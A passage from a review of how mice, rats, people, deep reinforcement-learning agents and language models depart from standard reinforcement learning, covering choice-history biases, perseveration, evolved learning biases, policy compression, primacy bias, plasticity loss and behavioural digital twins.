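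Silencing either region after the outcome had little effect when the researchers did it on random trials. When they did it on every trial for half a session, silencing the medial prefrontal cortex slowed the mice's adjustment after the better side changed, while silencing the motor region had at most a marginal effect. The difference between the regions was significant, but the groups had only seven and six mice. Weaker reward learning could explain the slower adjustment, but stronger perseveration would look the same on a learning curve.

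Lebedeva and colleagues suggest that the motor region might help compute the action prediction error in the tail of the striatum. Nobody has tested this, and one result counts against a simple connection. Extra dopamine in the tail did not bias free choices, and the wheel task is close to a free choice because its tone is uninformative. Perseveration in that task may therefore depend on another learning signal.

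The results also depend on the task. In an earlier study, damage to the secondary motor cortex made rats perseverate more in a maze with baited rewards, a setup that encourages alternation. Lebedeva and colleagues speculate that the region represents past choices in both tasks, and that other circuits use this information to favour repetition in one and switching in the other.

### Choice history between trials

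*History-based action selection bias in posterior parietal cortex* (Hwang, Dahlen and colleagues, 2017) describes mice that used their past choices to avoid repetition. The mice were trained to push a joystick forward or downward according to how stripes had moved on a screen two seconds earlier. They made many errors, and their earlier choices and outcomes helped predict which way they would push. Where past choices mattered, the mice tended to even out the two directions over about ten trials.

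Hwang and colleagues imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, which has strong connections with visual and motor areas. Before the stripes appeared, the neurons' combined activity closely matched the bias estimated with a behavioural model from the mouse's history. Silencing the region between trials weakened the influence of past choices, both alone and in combination with their outcomes. Silencing it after the stripes appeared did not change the use of history, so by then the bias no longer depended on this region.

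Silencing the parietal cortex between trials weakened both kinds of influence, so it doesn't separate repetition from reward learning. It does show that history can cause errors in some sessions and prevent them in others. The experimenters' program repeated a stimulus after an error and changed it after three rewarded trials in a row, so evening out their choices helped the mice, while a strong fixed preference for one direction hurt them. Silencing tended to lower accuracy in sessions where the mouse's bias had been helping, and to raise it where the bias had been reducing the water it earned.

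## Simulations and theory: when a departure pays

A departure that reduces an animal's reward in one setting can increase it in another, as Hwang and colleagues found with their mice. It might also benefit an animal with limits that an ideal observer doesn't have. Theorists have built models to find out when this happens.

### Food that grows back

A bird that has just stripped a bush of berries does better to try another bush and come back later. Most reversal tasks have nothing like this, because a side pays at the same odds however recently the animal chose it. López-Yépez, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Choice history effects in mice and humans improve reward harvesting efficiency*, argue that the influence of past choices looks like a flaw partly because experimenters have cut the link between past choices and future food. They restored the link by baiting the options, so that uncollected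 rewards wait. If an option gains a reward with probability p on each trial, the chance of finding one n trials after the last visit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With reward probabilities of 60% and 40%, the poorer side becomes the better choice on the second trial after it was last visited, when its chance of reward reaches 64%. With probabilities of 80% and 20%, it becomes the better choice on the eighth trial.

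The researchers simulated an "Oracle" that is given these exact chances and always takes the higher one. This strategy is very nearly, but not quite, the best because it doesn't account for how each choice changes later chances. With odds of 40% and 10%, as in the water task that Trepka and colleagues analysed, the Oracle chooses the poorer side every fifth trial, slightly more often than the best regular pattern.

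They ran the Oracle through 400 sessions, each with a randomly drawn pair of odds, and then predicted each choice from earlier ones. The Oracle tended to avoid the side it had just chosen and to favour the side it had chosen several trials before. The avoidance follows from the formula. The longer-term repetition probably appears because older choices indicate which side is richer in that session.

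Seven mice and 19 people showed the same combination. The people played a computer game in which they collected apples from two trees, and nobody told them how the apples grew back. To describe these choices, López-Yépez and colleagues combined a forgetting form of Q-learning with two action kernels, a fast one that discourages repetition and a slow one that encourages it. From the settings they fitted to the mice, one can compute how much a past choice changes the log odds of choosing the same side now:

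| Trials ago | Effect of the choice itself | Extra effect if it was rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.25 | +1.20 |
| 2 | +0.23 | +0.30 |
| 3 | +0.52 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.41 | 0.00 |

If the last choice was rewarded, its two effects almost cancel. If it went unrewarded, the mouse leans strongly towards the other side. So the quick alternation may largely be a response to unrewarded choices, as the researchers also suspect.

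In simulations of the baited task, models with an action kernel missed fewer rewards than models without one, and did nearly as well as a learner designed around the baiting rule. The best settings for the two-kernel model also resembled the animals', partly because the researchers allowed the fast kernel only negative weights and the slow kernel only positive ones, as they had seen in animals.

When the Oracle faces the animals' actual odds, fixed at 40% and 10%, its choices depend sharply on what it did exactly five trials earlier, but the animals' choices show no such spike. López-Yépez and colleagues suggest that the animals act as if the two odds could be anything. If so, their behaviour is optimal for an imagined set of tasks rather than the real one. Replenishing food also does not explain why the wheel-turning mice studied by Lebedeva and colleagues were so inclined to repeat their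 last choice.

### Letting the biases evolve

Hoxha and colleagues simulated the evolution of learning biases in many environments. Each agent had five "genes": a learning rate for good surprises, another for bad ones, the softmax β, and the speed and weight of an action kernel. In every generation, 1,000 agents each made 160 choices between two options. The 50 agents that chose the better option least often left no descendants, the 50 that chose it most often left two each, and the others left one each. The researchers ran this for 200 generations and repeated the process many times in each environment.

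In the stable environments, an agent learned about one pair of options for a fixed number of trials and then moved on to another pair. In the others, the better option sometimes became the worse one. The table gives the share of runs in which each bias evolved:

| Environment | Positivity bias | Perseveration |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, odds of 75% and 25%, 20 trials per pair | 100% | 36–52% |
| Same, but easier (95% and 5%) | 100% | 84% |
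| Same, but harder (55% and 45%) | 100% | 0% |
| Same, but poorer (55% and 5%) | 100% | 52% |
| Same, but richer (95% and 45%) | 36% | 80% |
| Same, but 80 trials per pair | 100% | 100% |
| Same, but 5 trials per pair | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reversal in 160 trials | 84–100% | 0% |
| 7 reversals | 52–96% | 0% |
| 31 reversals | 0% | 0% |

Positivity bias survived in most environments, except the rich one and those with very frequent reversals, where agents mostly evolved to learn more from bad outcomes. Failures are rare in a rich environment, so they are more informative about which option is worse. Suppose a learner adjusts four times as much after a success as after a failure. In the rich environment, it would eventually value the two options at 0.99 and 0.77, on a scale where a certain reward is worth 1. A learner with the opposite bias would value them at 0.83 and 0.17, which makes the better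 option much easier to pick out.

The same arithmetic does not explain why positivity bias evolved when the odds were 75% and 25%. With enough experience of both options, the learner with the fourfold bias would value them at 0.92 and 0.57, overrating both and making the gap between them smaller than it really is. This conflicts with Hoxha and colleagues' claim that the bias makes agents overrate good options and underrate bad ones. The bias probably helps because, once the agent has found the better option, an unlucky failure rarely makes it switch, so it never tries the other option often enough to overrate that one too.

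Perseveration helps only after an agent has found the better option, which fits its success in easy tasks and long learning periods. In all nine environments with reversals, the agents evolved a tendency to alternate instead. The researchers describe this as a growing urge to switch in anticipation of the next reversal. With seven reversals at fixed intervals, the kernel's average weight was −17 on a scale from −20 to 20. With about as many reversals at unpredictable times, it was only −4.4. Anticipation can explain this difference, but not why any alternation evolved when the timing was random. Alternation may have helped there by making agents check the option they had been neglecting.

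These results make it harder to explain the wheel-turning mice's strong perseveration by evolution, since their task included reversals. One important difference is that simulated evolution could improve how the agents learned from reward, while perseveration helped the mice only because they learned from reward so weakly.

The biases a population started with also affected which ones evolved. In the 75% and 25% environment, agents that started with strong perseveration still had some at the end of every run. When the population started with a positivity bias, perseveration never evolved. Both biases help an agent stay with a good option after unlucky outcomes, so an agent that has one may have little use for the other. A bias can therefore survive selection because the population started with it, even if a different bias would have served the same purpose.

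### Expecting more than two options

Rats that have learned to use a pattern in a sequence of trials stop using it after a single error. In *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions* (2020), Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues played ten rats a mixture of a high and a low tone. The louder tone indicated which of two ports held water. The correct port was the same as on the previous trial 70% of the time in some blocks of 200 trials, and 20% of the time in others.

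After a correct choice, the rats tended to repeat it in the repeating blocks and to switch in the alternating ones. This tendency grew over a run of five to ten correct trials that fitted the pattern, and one error removed almost all of it. The rats chose correctly on 76% of trials after a correct choice and 72% after an error.

The rats did not need to give up the pattern after an error. If a rat goes left and finds no water, the right port must have been correct. In a repeating block, the right port is then 70% likely to be correct on the next trial. The rat can learn exactly as much from the error as from a reward, and an ideal observer would use that information.

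The rats hadn't forgotten the pattern either. After their next correct choice, the earlier tendency returned at close to the strength it would have had without the error. Shortening the pause after an error made no difference. Six rats in a different sound task behaved the same way. Nine rats that had heard only random sequences did too, although their tendencies were weaker. Their behaviour suggests that rats bring this way of reacting to errors into the experiment.

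Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior*, propose that rats stop using the sequence after an error because they come from a world with many options. Recurrent networks trained only on the rats' two-option task learned to use the sequence after errors as well as after correct choices, so they outperformed the rats. Networks first trained on a task with more than two options behaved like the rats. After an error they kept an accurate record of the sequence, but it stopped influencing their choices.

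An error is much less informative when there are many options, because a success identifies the correct one while an error rules out only one of the wrong ones. Suppose that the correct option stays the same 70% of the time and otherwise moves to any of the others with equal probability. Leaving aside what the animal saw or heard, its best guess about the next trial would be right this often:

| Number of options | After a success | After an error | Guessing at random |
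|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 30% | 25% |
| 8 | 70% | 14% | 12.5% |

With eight options, an animal that ignores the sequence after an error loses almost nothing. If rats evolved among choices like these, this rule would have done them little harm before they were tested in a box with two ports.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers weakens this explanation. In *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task*, Molano-Mazon, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained 217 small networks on the two-option task alone. Early in training, all of them ignored the sequence after errors, as the rats do. About half later learned to use it, and networks were less likely to learn this if they were smaller or received less information about the previous trial. Rats might therefore ignore the sequence because using it after an error is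 hard for them, whatever their ancestors faced. The rats averaged about 56,000 trials each, so lack of practice seems an unlikely cause, but they may lack the capacity. Even if early training with many options is the right explanation, that training could represent a rat's own life before the experiment as easily as its evolution.

### Saving memory by repeating

Limited capacity can also produce repetition directly. The theory of *policy compression* starts from the idea that acting differently in different situations takes memory. Its measure of this memory is *policy complexity*, the average amount of information about the situation that goes into choosing an action. Policy complexity is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, and one bit for an agent that faces two equally common situations and always responds to each with a different action.

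Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the policy that earns the most reward under a limit on complexity:

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) e^(βQ(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and Q(s,a) is the reward that the action brings there. P(a) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations. β is lower when the limit on memory is tighter. The rule differs from the ordinary softmax rule only in the P(a) term, which makes the agent favour the actions it takes most often.

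P(a) depends on the policy and the policy depends on P(a), so one has to calculate them in turn until they agree. Suppose that a person sees a circle on 75% of trials and a square on the other 25%. Pressing left earns a point for a circle, pressing right earns a point for a square, and anything else earns nothing. With β at 2.2, the calculation goes like this:

| Round | Overall share of left presses, P(left) | Correct on circles (left) | Correct on squares (right) |
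|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 95% | 79% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | 73% |
| Final | 81% | 97.5% | 67.5% |

The first round follows the ordinary softmax rule and produces more left presses than right, because circles are more common. This raises P(left), which leads to still more left presses. By the end, the person presses left for about a third of the squares, although doing so has never earned them a point.

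This habit doesn't lower the person's score. Both the first policy and the final one earn a point on 90% of trials, because the extra errors on squares balance the extra successes on circles. But the final policy requires 0.34 bits of information about the shape, compared with 0.41 for the first. If β falls to 1.1 or below, the best policy is to press left every time, which earns a point on 75% of trials and requires no memory of the shapes. An agent that estimated P(a) from its own recent actions would have an action kernel, so limited memory could be a reason for Thorndike's law of exercise.

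Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. When one picture appeared three times as often as the others, people's errors on the other pictures were slightly biased towards its key. In another task, people preferred a key that worked for all three pictures, although two of the pictures also had a second key that worked equally well. With one second to respond instead of two, people more often pressed the common key when it was wrong.

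The two rival models in the study predicted none of these preferences. But a plain action kernel would predict at least the first two, so the results show that people favour common actions, but not that they do so to save memory. Most people also earned less reward than their policy's complexity allowed. Lai and Gershman accept that these people had other sources of error, perhaps including other kinds of perseveration.

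The theory also does not easily explain why the wheel-turning mice perseverated. Their tone was the same on every trial, so a mouse that always turned to the better side would need no information from it. Even if the current block counts as the situation, because a mouse has to remember which side is better, P(a) over a whole session is about 50% for both sides, since each is better about half the time. The formula predicts perseveration only if the mouse calculates P(a) from just its last few choices, which the memory limit alone does not imply.

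### Can an optimal account be wrong?

Each of these explanations describes conditions under which a behaviour that earns too little reward in the laboratory would be sensible. The standing objection is that someone who is free to choose the conditions can do this for almost any behaviour. For example, they could attribute alternation in mice to ancestral food sources that grew back, and repetition to saving memory.

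A numerical example illustrates the objection. Suppose a rat presses an empty lever 80% of the time and a full one 20% of the time. A softmax agent with β at 1 does the same if it values the empty lever at 1.39 more than the full one, since e^1.39 is about 4. A theorist can therefore call the rat optimal by supposing that leaving the empty lever carries a hidden penalty, large enough to offset the value of the food and still put the empty lever 1.39 ahead. If the rat had pressed the empty lever 60% of the time, a smaller penalty would have worked just as well.

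Some researchers deliberately reason backwards from behaviour. *Policy compression*, a summary of the theory, treats animals' often suboptimal behaviour as a hint that they "may be optimizing a different objective function". HealthExec describes inverse rational control, which infers the beliefs that best explain an animal's behaviour. This is a reasonable way to find a hypothesis, but the behaviour that suggested the hypothesis cannot also be used to test it.

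To test a theory, the theorist must fix the environment or the cost first and then predict something new. López-Yépez and colleagues did this with four more mice. Their formula predicts that an Oracle returns to the poorer side every second trial when the odds are 60% and 40%, every fourth trial at 70% and 30%, and every eighth at 80% and 20%. The mice should therefore alternate less as the odds move apart, a prediction that could easily have been wrong. They did alternate less, but not in the proportions the formula gives. The weight on their last choice was about −3.7 at 60% and 40%, almost the same at 70% and 30%, and −1.4 at 80% and 20%.

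Cutting the response time tested policy compression in the same way. A stricter test could measure how strongly people repeat actions, because the formula fixes that strength. In log-odds form, it gives log P(a) a weight of exactly 1, while an ordinary action kernel can have any weight. Researchers could also measure each person's working memory in a separate test and use it to predict how much that person favours common actions. In a step towards this, Lai and Gershman found that people who used complex policies in one task tended to do so in the others, but they estimated complexity from the same choices they wanted to explain.

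Evolved biases are harder to test, because an animal may keep them when the experimenter changes the task. The simulations of Hoxha and colleagues imply that animals from places where foraging usually succeeds should learn more from failure than animals from places where it usually fails. To test this, researchers would have to measure how often foraging succeeds in each place before studying how the animals learn.

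The two explanations lead to different predictions about the rats that ignore a sequence after an error. If the rats lack the capacity to use the sequence, an easier version of the task should help them start using it. If they have inherited a rule for a world with many options, making the task easier should change little, and even rats that had met only two-way choices since they were young should ignore the sequence after errors.

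## Artificial agents compared with animals, and agents built to resemble them

Before copying a way in which animals depart from standard reinforcement learning, an engineer should check whether artificial agents already do the same. Networks that learn from reward often rely too heavily on their first experiences, and some language models repeat themselves without reason, though nobody sets out to build agents that do either.

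### Agents that learn too much from their first steps

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described agents that fit their earliest experiences so closely that their later learning suffers. The researchers named this the *primacy bias* after a similar effect in people. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network with several layers to estimate values or choose actions. One agent used Soft Actor-Critic, a common program for controlling simulated robots, and had to make a four-legged robot run. The researchers trained it 100,000 times on its first 100 steps, then let it continue normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

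No engineer would train an agent that way, but an agent also performed poorly under a milder version, with nine updates per step instead of the usual one. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its stored experience to a new network, which quickly learned to run well. The failing agent therefore had the information it needed but could not learn from it, whereas a learner in the hot stove effect never collects the information.

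The way these programs store experience contributes to the problem. They keep past steps in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it, so early steps have more chances to be drawn than late ones. If an agent draws 256 stored steps after each new step, for a million steps, it will train on its thousandth step about 1,770 times but on its 500,000th only about 180 times. Such an agent is also not memoryless, unless the whole buffer is counted among its settings.

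Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset part or all of the network at intervals while keeping the buffer. On a set of robot-control tasks, this raised the typical score of Soft Actor-Critic from 501 to 656, and of a program that learns from images from 569 to 762. The agents usually regained their earlier performance within a few thousand steps of a reset. Performance fell sharply when the researchers emptied the buffer as well, which suggests that the agents needed to lose the habits they had formed but keep the experience those habits came from.

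Resets do not remove the imbalance in the buffer. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports a small experiment in which agents with resets still favoured old experience, and proposes sampling old steps less often.

These agents resemble the mice studied by Liebana and colleagues, whose side preference in the first days shaped their strategy weeks later. Early experience can therefore have lasting effects on both animals and artificial agents, but the consequences differ. The one-sided mice ended up about as accurate as the balanced ones, while the primacy bias can leave an agent far below the score it could reach.

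### Losing the ability to learn

Researchers now usually treat the primacy bias as part of a wider problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gets worse at learning new things. This differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it had already learned. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause is still unknown.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents with noisy observations. Random errors should cancel out if an agent gives all its samples equal weight, but an agent that overweights its early samples also overweights their errors. If agents do this, resets should help more as the noise increases. Resets did help more with noisier observations on the two harder of three robot tasks, but their advantage did not grow when the noise was in the robot's actions.

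Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity by adding random offsets to a network's outputs and checking what fraction of the resulting error a copy of the network could remove in a fixed number of training steps. If the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The loss of plasticity was greatest early in training. In the hardest conditions, however, the agent failed mainly because its value estimates grew out of control. Some researchers think that such growth, not overfitting, causes the primacy bias.

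The programs in these robot experiments learn values, but agents trained with policy-gradient methods also lose plasticity. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that in one widely used policy-gradient method, how much plasticity an agent loses depends on how widely its policy varies its actions.

Language models can lose plasticity without any reward learning. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models to predict text in eight languages, one after another, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. The smallest models, with 5 and 12 million parameters, got worse at this immediately after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters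 began to get worse only after the seventh cycle, or about 280 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. The largest, with 314 million, improved at first and declined later. Mixing the languages did not prevent the loss.

Larger models also did better in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), where early training on one kind of text made it harder for models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to learn another. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters lost only a little plasticity after learning three tasks in turn, so a short series of tasks may do little damage. All these models are tiny by current standards, so these results show that the effect exists in language models but not how much it matters in the largest ones.

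### When the early experience is the pretraining

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first stage serves as early experience for the second. In the second stage, the model gets better at problems it could already solve and learns little from those that require a new approach.

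They measured the range of problems a model can solve by the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts:

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that a single attempt succeeds is p. Suppose training raises a model's p from 50% to 95% on an easy problem but lowers it from 5% to zero on a hard one. Counting rewards would show only that the model's average success on one attempt rose from 27.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the model would almost certainly have solved both before training, and now it can solve only the easy one.

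Nguyen and colleagues used a small network that recognises images such as handwritten digits, so that they could control its early experience completely. They made some classes much rarer than others in the first stage of training, then rewarded the network for correct answers in the second. The range of images it could classify shrank during the second stage, which did not happen in a network that started from random weights. Training on the rare classes widened the range at first, but the network eventually forgot the common ones.

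Language models showed a similar trade-off. When trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems, they improved mostly on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to expand the range of problems a model could solve, but long training on them made it worse at easy ones. This may explain why some researchers find that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities and others find that it only strengthens existing ones.

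The name "primacy bias" is slightly misleading for language models. The four-legged robot learned almost nothing worth keeping in its first 100 steps, whereas a language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, so resetting the whole network would destroy the model. A narrower reset might still be useful, because fine-tuning can also start badly. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) reports that overfitting a model to one early batch of fine-tuning data harms its later learning, and proposes resets during fine-tuning.

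### Language models that repeat themselves

A language model can also do the kind of choice task that psychologists give animals. It reads a list of its earlier choices and their rewards, then chooses again. Its weights stay fixed during the task, so it is not acting as a standard reinforcement-learning agent, and its past choices can influence it in ways unrelated to reward.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a task with ten coloured buttons, each with a different average payoff, and 50 presses to earn as much as possible. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, tried only about 6.5 of the ten buttons, even when it reasoned in writing before each press. The smallest, with 2 billion, tried four. Both settled early on the best button they had found, which the paper calls *greediness*.

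Schmied and colleagues also tested for something closer to Thorndike's law of exercise. They wrote histories of random button presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and asked each model for its next choice. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the largest did so only 14% of the time. The smallest model behaved as if it had a strong action kernel, but it was copying a pattern the experimenters had written rather than repeating its own actions. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which continuing a pattern is often the right prediction.

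Reinforcement learning on similar tasks reduced the habit. When the history contained few repetitions, the smallest model's rate of choosing the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, although long runs of repetition still swayed it. In the mouse models, repetition strengthens whatever the animal does, including what it has learned from reward. The button-choosing models already tended to repeat before they were trained on reward, and the training had to overcome that tendency.

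The largest model could usually work out which button to explore, but it often chose greedily anyway. When the researchers asked it to calculate which button a good exploration strategy would press, its working was correct 87% of the time. But even when its working was correct, it pressed the recommended button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best-scoring button it had already tried. Having the model try every button once at the start removed most of the problem.

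Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested larger models on only two options, with 200 runs of 100 choices in each condition. In one condition both options paid 25% of the time. In the other, one paid 75% of the time and the other 25%. With the least random output settings, the results were:

| Model | Equal options: runs with at least 80% of choices on one side | Equal options: switches after a failure | Unequal options: choices of the better one |
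|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 3% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 9% | 96% |

People who did the equal version divided their choices about evenly on average. Rarely switching did not reduce the models' reward in that version, because the options were equally good, and it reduced their reward only a little in the unequal version. There, the models chose the better side far more often than the wheel-turning mice did, though the mice also faced reversals. This experiment had no reversal, so it cannot show how much reward the models would lose by switching so rarely when the better side changes.

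Wang and colleagues explain the results with a value learner that has a low learning rate and a very high β, the parameter that sets how closely choices follow values. This learner has no term for perseveration, so fitting it could make repetition look like slow learning, as happened in the human studies. A rough calculation suggests that the learner doesn't fully explain the results. If a reward counts as 1, the chosen option is worth about 0.25 on average in the equal condition. Even if the other option were worth nothing, a learner with β at 5, the maximum they allowed, would switch about 22% of the time. Two of the models switched after only 3% of failures. A higher β or a tendency to repeat could account for the difference, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding perseveration to the learner.

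The models in both studies are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Wang and colleagues made theirs answer with a single letter, without reasoning. The results therefore do not show how current models behave. In Schmied and colleagues' experiment, the tendency to copy frequent choices almost disappeared between the smallest model and the largest, but greediness persisted.

### Good news, bad news and contrary advice

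Language models also update unevenly, but not always with a positivity bias. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk as new evidence arrived. They changed their estimates more in response to evidence that the patient was getting worse than to equally strong evidence of improvement. The difference was about 5 percentage points for subtle evidence and 20 for strong evidence, and it remained after the researchers accounted for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall.

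*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found two opposing biases in a model. The model became more confident in an answer when it could see that the answer was its own, much as people seem to protect choices they have made freely. But it also gave opposing advice about 2.6 times the weight an ideal observer would, while weighing supporting advice almost correctly. This differs from confirmation bias, which leads people to give more weight to supporting advice.

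Neither experiment involved learning from reward. A model that raises its estimate of a patient's risk too readily may have a bias toward caution about illness, and would not necessarily learn more from failures than from successes in a choice task.

### What the proposals say

Liu and colleagues devote one sentence of their discussion to suggesting that animals' departures from standard reinforcement learning could inform AI design. They didn't build an agent that uses the rules they recovered from mice, and they don't say which departures an engineer should copy or what the resulting system should do better.

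Neither of the main departures they found is an obvious improvement. The negative baseline makes individual learning steps more erratic without changing their average direction. Taking larger steps after a run of rewards would go against common practice. Engineers often reduce the learning rate as training proceeds so that a program that already performs well doesn't disturb what it has learned. A mouse may benefit from larger steps when it is doing well, but researchers cannot identify that benefit just by predicting the mouse's choices.

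Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe (2025), in *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments*, make a much more detailed case, also without building a system. Their concern is that developers train most AI models once, slowly and at great cost, and then leave the weights fixed, while an animal has to keep adapting. They recommend several features of brains:

- Connections that change at many speeds, from fractions of a second to years. Some in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, can store an event after a single exposure.
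- Separate fast and slow memories. The hippocampus records the day's events and replays them during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them without losing older knowledge.
- Patterns of activity that hold information or switch abruptly between states, which would let a network change its behaviour without changing its weights.

They also propose testing AI on the tasks that neuroscientists give to animals, in which rules and rewards change without warning.

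Most of this has little to do with copying suboptimal habits. One exception is that animals keep exploring after the rules have become stable. This earns them less reward, but Durstewitz and colleagues consider it reasonable in a world that may change again.

They write that an animal rarely needs thousands of repetitions to learn a new rule and often needs only a few. That may be true of a trained animal when the rule of a familiar task changes. But mice needed thousands of trials to learn the striped-patch task from scratch, and even the trained wheel-turning mice were slow to adjust after a swap.

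Durstewitz and colleagues trace the replay of past experience in AI to replay in the rodent hippocampus. Replay lets agents learn more from each step, but it also strengthens the primacy bias.

### A brain-inspired rule put to the test

Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, did build an agent and measure its rewards. They started from a theory in which each neuron learns by predicting its own activity, and adapted it to Q-learning:

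Q ← Q + α π(a)(r − Q)

The only addition to the one-step rule is π(a), the probability the agent assigned to the action it took. The agent therefore learns a lot from actions it was likely to take and very little from unlikely ones.

Suppose α is 1, a success counts as +1 and a failure as −1. An agent has a favourite option, which it values at 0.8 and chooses 90% of the time. When the favourite fails, ordinary Q-learning lowers its value to −1 and the new rule lowers it to −0.82, so both agents quickly stop favouring it. Now suppose another option, with a value of 0 and a 5% chance of selection, succeeds. Ordinary Q-learning raises its value to 1 after that one success. The new rule raises it to only 0.05, so the agent needs more evidence before it adopts a new favourite.

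Chalmers and Luczak tested the rule on seven options whose odds changed every 100 steps, so that the best option became the worst. Ordinary Q-learning did better at first, but the new rule soon outperformed it. The rule also helped a small neural network in a task modelled on card sorting, where the correct categories changed every 100 steps.

The advantage reversed in both tasks when there were many options. An agent with no preference multiplies each learning step by a half when it has two options, but by a fiftieth when it has fifty. With many options, it can spend so long evaluating them that the odds change before it has chosen one. Chalmers and Luczak compare this to the "paradox of choice", in which people choose less well from a large selection, and to Hick's law, under which people decide more slowly when they have more options. But Hick's law concerns the time a single decision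 takes, while Chalmers and Luczak counted the trials an agent needed to form a preference.

The experiment shows that a rule inspired by neurons can help an agent adapt, but not that copying an animal's habits helps, because the rule differs from the habits in this report in three ways. It makes an agent quickly abandon a preferred action that starts to fail, whereas perseverating animals are slow to do so. It also gives more weight to bad outcomes, the opposite of positivity bias. Finally, an agent using it learns least from unlikely actions, whereas the rules recovered from mice resemble REINFORCE, in which unlikely actions cause the largest changes.

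Chalmers and Luczak also compared the new rule with fairly weak alternatives. They used the best learning rate for each program but tried only three levels of randomness in choice, and they did not include programs designed to detect changes. The new rule is better than plain Q-learning in these tasks, but it may not be better than what an engineer would otherwise use.

### Simulating a particular animal or person

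Whether to copy a suboptimal habit depends on what the agent is for. A digital twin of a particular animal or person has to include the habit. If a mouse perseverates, a twin that switches sides promptly would earn more reward but match the mouse's behavior less accurately. For example, Liu and colleagues' predictions of mouse choices became much worse when they forbade a negative baseline.

They fitted their model to a group of mice, so it is not yet a twin of any one mouse. It also predicts one choice at a time, using the mouse's real choices up to that point. A twin used for experiments has to produce its own choices, often under rewards that the real animal never had.

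Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, shows why accurate prediction is not enough. Xie simulated people choosing among four options whose rewards drifted, so the rule behind every choice was known. In one version, the choices depended only on learned reward values, apart from some random ones. Xie trained several networks to predict the choices, then replaced each simulated person's past rewards with someone else's while leaving the past choices alone. From the scores one can work out the typical probability that each predictor gave to the actual choice:

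| Predictor | With the real rewards | With someone else's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The rule that produced the choices | 70% | 9% |
| A fine-tuned language model | 68% | 56% |

The language model predicted almost as well as the true rule but hardly reacted when the rewards changed. It could predict well without relying much on the rewards because somebody who keeps choosing an option has probably been doing well with it, so past choices indicate past rewards. A version trained without seeing any rewards still reached 62%. The other networks also reacted too weakly to changes in the rewards. The models ranked differently in a second task.

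If a researcher used a twin like this to find out how a mouse would respond to a new reward schedule, the twin would wrongly predict that the mouse would carry on much as before, and the researcher might take this for perseveration. Copying a habit can therefore make a twin less accurate if the habit is an artefact of the model. For example, a twin whose negative baseline only reflects a drifting side preference would wrongly predict that making the mouse turn left several times will strengthen its preference for the left.

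Digital twins of people have so far mostly answered survey questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), one large project gave language models more than 500 answers from each person and had the models predict that person's other answers. The predictions were right 71.7% of the time, which is about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers later. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the project examined. As in Xie's simulations, good predictions of individual answers did not guarantee the right response to a change in conditions.

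### Being predictable to people

People might find it easier to predict an agent that learns as people or animals do. There is little evidence for this, and some of it suggests that an agent's consistency matters more than its likeness to people or animals.

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), survey respondents predicted the results of five experiments, both for people and for language-model twins of those people. Their predictions were accurate, meaning the true effect fell within the margin of error, in all five experiments for people but in only two for the twins. Although the twins were designed to imitate people, they did not do so well enough for intuitions about people to apply to them. People may even be more overconfident about an agent that is nearly human than about one that is plainly different.

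People can also learn to anticipate a system that doesn't resemble them, if they get feedback and the system's behavior follows a stable pattern. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned from experience how an AI system's stated confidence related to its accuracy. When the system was overconfident, they adjusted their basic trust in it more after its errors than after its correct answers.

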